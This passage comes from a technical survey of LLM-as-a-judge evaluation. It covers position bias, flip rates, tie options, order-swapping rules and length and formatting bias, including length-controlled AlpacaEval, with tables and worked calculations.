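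The 15 judges often disagreed about individual pairs even when their overall consistency was similar. At most three judges disagreed with the most common verdict on more than half of the MT-Bench comparisons, while eight or more disagreed with it on fewer than 2%. Position bias was most common on the pairs that divided the judges.

### When there is nothing to choose between

Identical answers are as close as two answers can be, and Zheng and colleagues' judges always called them a tie. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) examined how much this test proves. They call any preference between two exact copies of an answer "dark current", after the current that a light sensor produces in darkness.

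In a small controlled study, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B each called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical text. When both answers were blank, however, Llama picked a winner every time. The researchers then built 60 pairs in which both answers met the same requirements in different words. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could call a tie.

| Judge | Same slot twice | Same answer twice | Winner in one order only | Tie twice |
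|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5 | 0 | 21 | 34 |

Llama made no mistakes on the duplicate test, but its choice depended on position in 58 of 60 equivalent pairs. Recognising a copy is apparently much easier than recognising that two different texts are equally good.

On equal pairs, Qwen2.5-14B also never called a tie in both orders, and its choice followed the slot more than half the time. This preference did no measurable harm on unequal pairs, where the model chose the better answer every time, even when that answer met just one more requirement than the other. With the same one-requirement gap, Llama chose the better answer in 61% of comparisons. It reached 100% only at the widest gap tested, five requirements.

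A judge can also pass the duplicate test by calling too many ties. With a stricter prompt, Qwen2.5-32B stopped picking winners among the equivalent pairs, but its success rate on pairs that differed by one requirement fell from 94% to 50%. On 102 pairs from RewardBench 2, the same judge never preferred one duplicate over the other with either prompt. When the two answers differed, it chose the better one 82.4% of the time with the original prompt and 58.8% with the stricter one. Its ties rose from 1 to 67 out of 204 judgments.

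Newer judges did better on equivalent answers in at least one setting. Three models, including gpt-oss-120b, called a tie on all 96 pairs of programs that do the same thing but are written differently, whichever program came first. The programs were simple, and the prompt told the judges to ignore style, length and efficiency.

### Consistent judges can still be wrong

If a judge picks the same answer when the order is swapped, that rules out position bias but not other errors. For example, a judge that always prefers the answer with more headings will be consistent in this sense. The MT-Bench verdicts on mathematics were among the most consistent of any category, yet GPT-4 often accepted wrong answers there.

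Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, measured position bias separately from randomness. They asked four small open-weight judges for brief reasoning, a confidence score and then a verdict on 534 JudgeBench pairs. Swapping the order of the answers flipped between 31.5% (Qwen3-4B) and 50.4% (Qwen3-1.7B) of verdicts. On a sample of 100 pairs, repeating the original order changed no verdicts, while swapping it changed between 19 and 47, so randomness played no visible part.

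When swapping the order of the answers didn't change the judges' verdicts, those verdicts were right 60% to 69% of the time. When swapping did change them, the verdicts in the original order were right 47% to 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

Position bias can hide a worse fault, a preference for the more polished answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open-weight judges on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. Averaging each judge's verdicts over both orders lowered mean accuracy from 48.3% to 45.6%. Verdicts that flipped with the order had been pulling the scores up towards 50%, as they had for the weaker judges in the original LLMBar study. Averaging cancelled out these flips and exposed the preference for polish.

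*FiRE* (2026), a benchmark for ranking translations, found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 were generally more consistent than other judges. But order sensitivity didn't fully explain why the judges agreed less with people on hard cases.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Norman and colleagues measured flip rates for 17 judges in the spring of 2026. The average flip rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. The table shows nine of the judges, with their accuracy on JudgeBench.

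| Judge | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Accuracy, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 95.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 8.5% | 92.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.2% | 11.5% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8% | 18.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% | 66.4% |
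| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% | 64.5% |

Judges that could identify the correct answer on JudgeBench rarely flipped there, and the two best flipped less than on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 flipped more than three times as often. This suggests that flipping depends on the quality gap the judge can detect. A right and a wrong solution may be far apart in quality, but they look equally good to a judge that can't work out the answer.

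However, a low flip rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. Claude Opus 4.6 flipped on 12.6% of pairs when Yin and colleagues asked it for a direct verdict.

Norman and colleagues' unsigned bias score is harder to interpret. In a forced choice, it can't exceed half the flip rate, but Qwen 3 8B's published score is 0.192 and half its flip rate is 0.095. The treatment of ties or a difference in scale may explain the mismatch. A judge with a low score can still be inconsistent. GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.013 but flipped on 13.7% of pairs. Some of those flips were probably random, since it was also one of the least repeatable judges.

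Judges flip much more often on summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four judges chose between summaries of the same article and similar length, with no tie allowed. When the article came before the summaries, GPT-4o-mini flipped on 28% of pairs, GPT-5-mini on 27%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 53%. When it came after them, the rates were 46%, 49%, and 33%, respectively. gpt-oss-120b flipped on about 24% to 25% of pairs with either layout. Position should matter most when pairs are close and the judge must choose one, as in this test.

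Recent studies also disagree on direction:

- *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on SummEval, another set of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders on 794 pairs and the first slot on just one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second slot, by 273 pairs to 27, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was closer to neutral, at 68 to 38.
- *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare responses that contained advertising. Most leaned towards the second version, Llama-4-Maverick leaned towards the first, and GPT-5.4 showed no clear lean.
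- *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of political science replications, found that one model flipped on 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. It leaned slightly towards the second option in the first study and had almost no lean in the other. Its developer had reported a lean towards the first option.

Lukassen and colleagues found that order had little effect on the even newer judges they tested, such as GPT-6.1 Sol. Position bias is therefore small for current models on some tasks, but the results on summaries are a reason to measure it again for each new model.

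### Where the preference comes from

Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias came from the training data or from the left-to-right design of language models, but tested neither explanation. Later researchers proposed that judges fall back on position when they can't decide. The three explanations are compatible, because the design can make order matter, training can determine which position the judge favors, and how close the two answers are in quality can determine whether that preference decides the verdict.

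Position bias is possible because most language models use causal attention, which means that each token can draw only on the tokens before it. A judge can therefore use the first candidate when processing the second, but not the reverse. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) removed this asymmetry with a method called PINE. It lets the tokens of each candidate attend to the other candidate and assigns the candidates' relative positions from the model's attention values instead of their order in the prompt, so swapping the candidates has no effect.

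Without PINE, the order of the answers affected up to 48% of RewardBench examples, depending on the model. PINE made the judges more accurate as well as more consistent, especially on reasoning problems. Blocking all attention between the two answers also treats them equally, but it worked much less well, probably because a judge needs to relate the answers to compare them.

That consistency follows from the construction, so it doesn't show why an unmodified judge prefers a particular slot. Causal attention can't be the whole reason, because larger models in the study tended to favour the first candidate and smaller ones the last. In seven of the summary study's eight settings, the judge favoured whichever slot was next to the article, which further complicates the explanation.

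Training must at least partly determine which position a model favours, because it sets the weights that control how the model responds to order. In Llama-2 7B, *UniBias* (2024) found attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that favoured the first option whatever the options contained. Other heads consistently prioritised the last example in the prompt.

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested such components by switching them off while the judge was running. In experiments on 41 judges, switching off the heads most responsible for position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. This is good evidence that those heads help cause the bias, though much of it remained. J1's lower flip rates after training on both orders show that training can change the position preference. None of these studies traces the bias to particular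 training data.

The fallback explanation has the most behavioural evidence. Qwen2.5-14B chose by position on many equivalent pairs but never when one answer was better, and strong judges rarely changed their verdict when the answers were swapped on JudgeBench problems they could solve. The summary study supports the explanation less clearly, because pairs whose verdicts flipped were only negligibly more similar in wording and structure than pairs whose verdicts didn't. But similar wording is a poor guide to how hard a choice is, and nearly all of those summaries were close.

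Shaik and colleagues' results allow a more direct check of whether position decides the verdict when a judge is undecided. If it does, a small gap between the verdict tokens' logits should predict that swapping the answers will flip the verdict. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random pair that flips above a random pair that doesn't, so random guessing scores 0.5. The logit gap scored 0.743 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.518 for Llama-3.1-8B, barely better than chance.

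The models' internal activations just before the verdict were more informative. A simple classifier trained on them scored 0.850 for Qwen3-8B and 0.621 for Llama. For all four models, it beat a combination of stated confidence, logits, answer lengths and the judge's choice. It also worked on MT-Bench without retraining, with scores from 0.685 to 0.853. A developer with access to a judge's activations might use such a classifier to decide which pairs to judge a second time, but Shaik and colleagues didn't test whether that would save computation.

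## Judging in both orders: what swapping repairs

A developer who can't remove position bias from a judge can still control how it affects the results. One way is to judge every pair twice, swapping the candidates for the second call. Another, which takes half as many calls, is to judge each pair once with the candidates in random order.

### Four rules and their costs

| Rule | Calls per pair | Result when the two orders disagree |
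|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | Unknown, because the judge sees only one order |
| Agree or tie | 2 | A tie |
| Agree or toss a coin | 2 | A random winner |
| Average, then decide | 2 | The candidate with the higher average probability or score wins |

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) includes a short program for the first rule. It picks the order of the candidates at random, gets a verdict from the judge, and matches the winning slot to the original candidate. The program doesn't save the order, but a developer should, because without that record nobody can check whether the first slot won too often.

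Zheng and colleagues called random order the more aggressive method, suited to large samples, and used the more conservative agree-or-tie rule themselves.

In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) pick the best of eight solutions in a knockout tournament, usually with five prompted judges voting on each match. Each judge assesses one aspect, such as logical soundness, and sees the two solutions in both orders. If its two verdicts disagree, its vote goes to one of the two at random.

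The coin toss wastes most of the value of the second call. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that a judge chooses X in the first and second order. If the judge must choose and the calls are independent, X wins with probability

p₁p₂ + ½[p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)] = (p₁ + p₂)/2,

which is also the probability that X wins after one call in random order. (Guan and Du's judges may state no preference, so the match isn't exact for them.) Treating a contradiction as an abstention would make better use of the second call. Suppose two of five judges reliably prefer the better solution and the other three contradict themselves. With abstentions, the better solution always wins 2–0. With random votes, it loses one time in eight.

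The second call also increases token use. Guan and Du estimate that their method can use about four times as many input tokens as judging each solution separately, because each comparison contains two solutions and runs twice.

### One hundred pairs

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs and must choose a winner each time. It decides 70 by content and gets 56 of those right. On the other 30, it picks whichever response comes first.

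| Rule | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, one call | (56 + 15)/100 | 71% on average |
| Both orders, ties worth half | (56 + 15)/100 | 71% |
| Both orders, ties dropped | 56/70 | 80% on 70 pairs |
| Both orders, ties counted as wrong | 56/100 | 56% |

The first two figures always match. On a pair that flips, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so half credit is the average of the two. The 80% is also correct, but it covers only the pairs where the judge picked the same answer in both orders.

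These differences may explain Soumik's mixed results with the agree-or-tie rule. The rule raised Gemini Flash's accuracy by 4.7 points, while Gemini Pro, GPT-4o and Llama gained between 0.7 and 3.0 points, which could be chance. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, every judge lost between 3 and 13 points. Those pairs all have a clear winner, and Soumik presumably counted ties as wrong, because giving them half credit would have left average accuracy unchanged. In datasets where some gold labels are ties, turning a flip into a tie can make the verdict correct.

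Now suppose the same 100 pairs compare two models, M and N, and the 70 decided on content split 35 to 35. If M always comes first, it also wins the other 30 pairs, so its win rate is 65%. With random order or swapping, its win rate is the correct 50%.

If M is better and wins 49 of the 70 content decisions, its win rate is 79% when it always comes first and 49% when it always comes second. Balancing the order gives 64%. In general, if f is the flip rate and w is M's share of the content decisions, then

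balanced win rate = (1 − f) · w + f/2.

Swapping therefore removes the bias towards one model, but the undecided pairs still pull the win rate towards 50%. Two judges with the same preference for M can produce different win rates because one changes its verdict more often when the order is swapped.

Dropping ties undoes this compression and can make a lead look easier to confirm. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) measured the effect on human votes from Chatbot Arena, where the median pair of models tied in 11.4% of votes. For a fairly close pair, at the 10th percentile, the lead was 0.133 with ties dropped. Giving ties half credit reduced it to 0.105 and raised the number of votes needed to detect it reliably from 186 to 300.

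Swapping also shows which pairs the judge couldn't decide, which a single call can't do. But it doesn't make the judge more discerning, so the 14 wrong content decisions stay wrong. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that averaging over orders doesn't correct a model's preferences, so lower disagreement doesn't guarantee accuracy.

### A second call or a new question

For a leaderboard, it may be better to use the second call on another question. When each pair is judged in both orders and M is ahead 49 to 21, its lead is 28 pairs. If the models were equal, chance would typically produce a lead of about √70 = 8.4 pairs, so M's lead is 3.3 times the noise. With one call per pair in random order, the expected lead is still 28, but the 30 undecided pairs add noise and the ratio falls to 28/√100 = 2.8. Using the other 100 calls on 100 new questions would raise the expected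 lead to 56 and the ratio to 56/√200 = 4.0.

By this calculation, new questions are more useful than swapped calls unless the judge flips on more than half the pairs. The calculation assumes that the developer has more questions of the same kind and can generate new responses cheaply. It applies only to totals, because a developer who needs the best answer to one particular question can't replace that question with another.

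A test of a different ordering problem also suggests that exact balance isn't necessary. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order in which a scoring prompt listed the possible scores. With ten calls per item, random and exactly balanced orders produced nearly the same correlation with human scores, and about three calls gave most of the gain.

### Averaging before deciding

Of the four rules, only averaging can be expected to beat 71% on all 100 pairs. It uses how strongly the judge leaned in each order, which the other rules discard. It can therefore pick a winner in a flipped pair that the agree-or-tie rule would count as a tie. If averaging picked the right response on 60% of the 30 undecided pairs, accuracy would rise to 74%.

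Wang, Zhang and Choi found a much larger gain for Llama-3.1-8B when the prompt allowed ties. Taking the most likely verdict in each order and then combining the two verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench and 57.5% on MT-Bench. Averaging the probabilities first and then taking the most likely verdict gave 73.1% and 78.1%. Combining verdicts produced many ties, worth half a point each, on pairs where the probabilities favoured the right response.

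This method picks a clear winner even when the average is close to a tie, so its mistakes are more confident. On RewardBench, its mean squared error rose from 0.240 to 0.265. Keeping the average as a graded preference instead of rounding it to a winner gave an accuracy of 73.2% and lowered the error to 0.222.

The method needs access to the probabilities, and it can draw less information from them when a written explanation has pushed them close to 0 or 1.

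### What a tie option does

The agree-or-tie rule records a tie when the judge's two verdicts contradict each other. A prompt can also let the judge declare a tie, which should help if position mainly decides the pairs that the judge finds equal. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* tested this in November 2026. Four judges compared four models' summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, for a total of 1,200 pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, with and without a tie option.

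The next table gives percentages of pairs. The third column is the flip rate when the judge had to pick a winner, and the other four columns show the results when it could call a tie.

| Judge | Article placed | Flips, no tie option | Same slot twice | Tie in one order | Tie in both | Same summary twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | first | 28.0 | 24.0 | 13.7 | 5.2 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | first | 27.1 | 12.8 | 26.4 | 12.6 | 48.2 |
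| gpt-oss-120b | first | 25.2 | 14.3 | 24.2 | 8.1 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | first | 53.2 | 69.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | last | 45.9 | 42.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | last | 48.6 | 32.3 | 24.8 | 4.9 | 37.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | last | 23.7 | 18.1 | 13.3 | 2.8 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | last | 32.7 | 30.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.2 |

Outright flips became less common in seven of the eight rows. But a verdict also depends on the order if it is a tie in one order and a win in the other. When both kinds of disagreement are counted, the rate rose in six rows. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, it rose from 27.1% to 39.2%.

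Most ties disappeared when the order was swapped. Excluding DeepSeek, the judges called a tie in at least one order on 1,643 pairs, but in both orders on only 404. When a judge called a tie in one order, it picked a winner in the other about 60% of the time. Ties called in both orders do seem meaningful, since the two summaries in those pairs were somewhat more alike than in pairs where the judge picked a winner in both orders.

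DeepSeek almost never called a tie, but when the prompt put the article first, its verdict flipped between orders much more often if ties were allowed. The share of its verdicts favoring the summary shown first rose from 75.6% to 84.5%. Allowing ties evidently changed its choices between the two summaries, perhaps because the prompt no longer required it to pick a winner.

The researchers repeated part of the test three times, using identical prompts that put the article last. GPT-5-mini's total disagreement was between 42% and 46% without the option and between 57% and 59% with it, so the increase wasn't noise. They didn't repeat the article-first tests. They also varied how much gpt-oss-120b reasoned, with one run per setting. Its share of tie verdicts fell from 12.7% at low effort to 2.3% at high effort, so a developer who changes the reasoning setting should measure the tie rate again.

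The tie option worked better when the judge first assessed each summary separately on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, then compared the two on each criterion. This version reduced total disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with the same four-criterion prompt without assessments or ties.

That starting point was a weak one, since GPT-4o-mini's disagreement with the article last was 82.2%, against 45.9% with the plain forced choice. Compared with the plain forced choice, the full method reduced disagreement in seven of the eight settings, but for GPT-4o-mini with the article first it rose from 28.0% to 36.0%. (The comparison is rough, because one prompt asks about overall quality and the other about four criteria.)

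Much of the remaining consistency came from ties. Between 51% and 67% of the criterion-level results were ties in both orders, and only 9% to 29% had a consistent winner. Many ties are plausible for fluency, since current models all write fluently. Judges usually picked a winner more often on informativeness, where they also flipped most often. When GPT-4o-mini picked a winner in both orders, it chose the same slot both times, and therefore a different response, in 42% to 51% of cases, so its choices were not much more consistent than random picks.

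The study had no human labels, so it can't show whether the ties were right. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, the judges' ties were appropriate on pairs where people didn't commit to a preference either, but not on the pairs described earlier, where people agreed. A developer should therefore look at the tie rate on each kind of pair, along with the flip rate.

### Worked examples and aligned segments

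Other remedies try to make the judge less sensitive to order within a single call. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write three sample judgments, one in which A was better, one in which B was better and one tie, and added them to the MT-Bench prompt. The samples made GPT-4 more consistent but no closer to people's choices, and they reversed GPT-3.5's bias.

GPT-4's remaining inconsistent verdicts also shifted from mostly favouring the first slot to slightly favouring the second. The share favouring the first fell from 30.0% to 10.0%, while the share favouring the second rose from 5.0% to 12.5%. The examples may have led the judges to call more ties, which would raise consistency by itself, but the published figures don't separate ties from stable choices. The examples also make each call four times as expensive, while swapping only doubles the cost.

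*Split and Merge* (2023) introduced PORTIA, which splits both answers into segments, matches segments with comparable content and shows the judge the matched segments together. It is based on the idea that long answers are hard for both people and models to compare as wholes. PORTIA is meant to keep the verdict the same in either order, J(q, c₁, c₂) = J(q, c₂, c₁).

The layout doesn't guarantee this, because one segment of each matched pair still has to come first. It does put the claims that the judge has to compare closer together. Splitting could make some qualities harder to judge, such as how well an essay's argument develops. PORTIA is designed only to reduce position bias, not to improve the judge's reasoning.

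### Several explanations, and people for the hard cases

Wang, Li and colleagues combined swapping with repeated sampling. Their judges wrote an explanation and then scored both answers, and repeated this several times. The answer with the higher average score won. They tested this on the 80 pairs of Vicuna and ChatGPT answers described earlier, with the majority vote of three annotators as the gold label. The table gives accuracy in percent.

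| Method | Explanations per pair | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first, then explanation | 1 | 52.7 | 44.4 |
| Explanation first | 1 | 56.5 | 52.6 |
| Explanation first | 3 | 58.7 | 53.2 |
| Explanation first | 6 | 60.9 | 55.6 |
| Explanation first, both orders | 3 + 3 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Both orders, people judge 20% of pairs | 3 + 3 | 73.8 | 71.3 |

The fairest test of swapping is to compare the fourth and fifth rows, since both use six explanations. Swapping added 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for ChatGPT. On 80 pairs, that is about one more correct verdict for GPT-4 and two or three for ChatGPT, so the advantage could be due to chance. Six explanations cost $6.38 with GPT-4, about three times as much as one.

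For the last row, the researchers sent people the pairs on which the six verdicts varied most. They measured the variation by entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of the six verdicts that are wins, ties or losses for one answer. Six identical verdicts give an entropy of 0, while three wins and three losses give 0.69.

The large gain in that row was partly guaranteed, because people judged 16 of the 80 pairs and their majority vote, which was also the gold label, was correct by definition. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 11.3 points, or nine pairs, so it had been wrong on nine of the 16, compared with about six expected in a random sample. For ChatGPT, the same calculation gives ten errors, compared with six or seven expected by chance. Choosing pairs with unstable verdicts therefore found more mistakes than random choice would have, although GPT-4 had already been right on seven of the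 16.

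## Length bias and the pull of formatting

A judge has a length bias only if it favours the longer of two equally good answers, or favours length more than people do. Counting how often the longer answer wins isn't enough to show this, because longer answers are often better, since they cover more of the question or show their working, and people often prefer them. Swapping the order of the candidates doesn't reveal a preference for long answers either.

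### When the longer answer deserves to win

The science summaries in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* show that a raw count of wins for the longer summary is ambiguous. When four judges compared the models' first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which a judge picked a winner. The researchers then cut every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. A program counted the words in each draft and reported the gap from the target, and the model rewrote the summary until it was within 10%. After that, the longer summary won only 57% of the time.

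The researchers attribute the drop to the removal of length bias, but a longer summary can also contain more facts, and shortening it removes some of them. The study had no human labels, so it can't show how much of the 74% was due to the longer summaries being better.

A correlation between length and verdict has the same weakness. Norman and colleagues found that the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers had a correlation below 0.011 with the verdict for all 21 judges. The summary study found about 0.25 on its first drafts. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from their single prompt, and their values are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, two unrelated quantities would typically correlate at around 0.02 by chance, yet 17 of the 21 judges were below 0.005. It would be worth checking how the calculation matched lengths to verdicts.

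Comparing judges with people is more informative. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than its annotators did, and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them about 2 points less than the annotators did. When annotators called a pair a tie but the judge did not, the judges chose the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. These pairs are closer to a real test of bias because people saw no difference in quality between the responses.

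### Padding an answer without improving it

The other way to hold quality fixed is to edit the text. A tester can pad an answer with filler or repeat part of it in other words, then check whether the judge prefers the longer version. Truncating an answer is a useful control, because the judge should then prefer the full version.

Zheng and colleagues ran the first well-known test of length bias in 2023. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased items above the original ones, so a list of five items became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

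Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). With so few answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be from about 1% to 28%, but the gap between GPT-4 and the other two is far too large to be chance.

In the paper's printed example, a user asks about the central dogma of molecular biology. The original answer lists transcription and translation, and the padded one lists each of them twice. GPT-3.5 called the padded answer "more detailed and accurate", and Claude-v1 called it more in-depth. GPT-4 identified the repetition and chose the original. The padded answer came first. If all 23 pairs had that order, position bias probably added to the failures, because both weaker judges had a strong bias towards the first answer on close pairs.

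The prompt may contribute to length bias, because the default MT-Bench template asks the judge to consider "level of detail" and also to ignore length. A judge that mistakes repetition for detail can break the second instruction by following the first. Both weak judges cited detail as the reason for their choice.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Padding tests detect length bias but don't correct leaderboard scores for it. AlpacaEval's developers at first didn't correct for length, because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers in the data they analysed. But once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, a model could move up it by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* demonstrated this by adding one instruction to the tested model's prompt. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as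 much detail as possible.

The correction asks what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For tested model m, baseline b and instruction x,

P(judge prefers m) = logistic(model + length + instruction),

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and the three terms are

- model: θₘ − θ_b, the overall difference between the two models
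- length: φ · tanh(d/s), where d is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, s is the standard deviation of that difference over all instructions, and φ is how strongly length sways the judge
- instruction: (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ, where γₓ is how hard the instruction is for the baseline and ψ is how much that difficulty matters for each model.

The tanh function flattens out, so a second standard deviation of extra length adds much less than the first. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over the 805 instructions.

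A hypothetical model has φ = 1 and a model term of −0.4, which makes it slightly worse than the baseline. The table shows three instructions on which it writes longer answers.

| Instruction term | Extra length (d/s) | Length term | P(win), as judged | P(win), length term set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 70.3% | 52.5% |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.96 | 63.7% | 40.1% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 39.2% | 28.9% |
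| Average | | | 57.8% | 40.5% |

The model appears to beat the baseline, but only because of its longer answers.

On the real leaderboard, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's win-rate range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also changed many models' ranks. An older GPT-4 version that wrote short answers rose 20 places, as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. An open Mistral model with answers more than twice as long fell eight places. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This increase is encouraging but not conclusive (bootstrap p = 0.07).

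The researchers also tried to cheat their own measure. They cut GPT-4's bad answers to a few characters so that the regression would attribute the losses to short length and adjust for them. This raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. With a penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model term first, the win rate rose only to 12.2%. A simpler correction that others had proposed, averaging a model's win rates on its longer and shorter answers, was much easier to cheat.

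### Does the correction remove real quality?

Some long answers win because they are better, and correcting for length can penalize them. Suppose a model writes long answers on subjects it handles well and short ones on subjects it handles poorly. Its long answers win on merit, but the regression attributes those wins to length, which raises φ. Setting the length term to zero then removes credit the model earned.

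Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, gave this objection an exact form. In their model, each answer i has its own quality θᵢ and a length feature xᵢ, and the judge has a bias c. What the judge responds to is θᵢ + c·xᵢ. For any number δ, the replacements

θᵢ → θᵢ + δxᵢ and c → c − δ

leave that sum unchanged. If a judge prefers a long answer to a short one by one unit, the long answer may be one unit better with no bias, or equally good with a bias of one. Both accounts predict the same verdicts on every pair, so no number of comparisons can decide between them. When software reports a single value for c anyway, the value comes from an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated.

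The exact result doesn't apply to AlpacaEval's regression, because the regression gives a model one quality term for all its answers instead of one for each. It can therefore estimate length bias from how the model's results vary with length. But this assumes that a model's longer answers aren't better than its shorter ones, after adjusting for the instruction's difficulty.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), a paper on training methods, points out that the estimate also requires both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. If a model's answers are always at least three standard deviations longer than the baseline's, tanh(d/s) is between 0.995 and 1 on every instruction, so the length term is nearly constant. The regression then can't separate it from the model term, and the penalty on φ determines how the effect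 is divided between the two.

The correction can do harm when the assumption fails. On SummEval, where people gave longer summaries higher scores, Xu and colleagues' correction reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. The correction helped on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. In the largest group, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer response 40% of the time, although the longer response was correct only 13% of the time. Correcting for length and formatting raised accuracy on that group from 58% to 86% and hardly changed it on the natural pairs. This version of the correction was fitted using the gold labels, which a developer usually lacks. In simulations, correcting stopped helping once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

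Length-Controlled AlpacaEval says its correction suits someone who wants to compare models as if their answers had the same length. That comparison is narrower than asking which model is better, but it is still useful. If the correction mostly removed quality that people value, the leaderboard should have moved away from the Arena's human votes, but it moved slightly closer. This is only partial support for the correction, because Arena voters may themselves favor long or well-presented answers.

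The other reply is to collect better data. Xu and colleagues built the padding test into the leaderboard by writing the same content at two lengths and having judges compare the versions. The shared quality cancels out, leaving only the effects of length and position. To measure how informative the verdicts were about c, they varied c and checked how much the log-likelihood changed. With ordinary comparisons the change was exactly zero, even with 26 times as many. With 40 pieces of content written at both lengths, it was 172.7, which is very strong evidence about c.

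A developer who can't rewrite the answers can check the correction against trusted labels and use it only if the corrected verdicts agree with those labels at least as well as the raw verdicts do. In their tests, Xu and colleagues found that this check never approved a harmful correction when it used ten or more labels, though they can't rule out an error rate of up to 6%. The check was also overcautious, and even with 40 labels it approved the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was a false signal.

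### Soumik's controlled pairs

Soumik measured length and formatting bias in the same five judges, using 375 pairs written for the purpose. Fifty pairs compared a short answer, averaging 64 words, with an expanded version, averaging 178, that added elaboration but no new facts. Another 25 compared a full answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length. Fifty contained two identical answers. Fifty more presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text, and Soumik also showed these in reverse order. The remaining 150 compared answers from different models.

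An unbiased judge should call a tie on every pair except the truncated ones. The bias score, as defined earlier, is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other. The second and third columns of scores show length bias when the judge had to reason step by step, and when Soumik combined step-by-step reasoning with a scoring rubric and an order swap.

| Judge | Length bias, baseline | With step-by-step reasoning | With combined method | Markdown bias, baseline |
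|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | +0.68 |

Llama and both Gemini models favoured the longer answer. Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise answers, but its score of −0.12 on 50 pairs is a margin of only six verdicts, which chance alone would often produce if Claude picked a winner on most pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the pairs, and 16 of the 50 "expansions" were shorter than the originals. Soumik scored those by their actual length.

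On the truncated pairs, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A judge that chose answers only by length would do equally well, so this result alone is weak evidence about bias. It does rule out the possibility that GPT-4o and Claude scored near zero because they couldn't distinguish a complete answer from an incomplete one.

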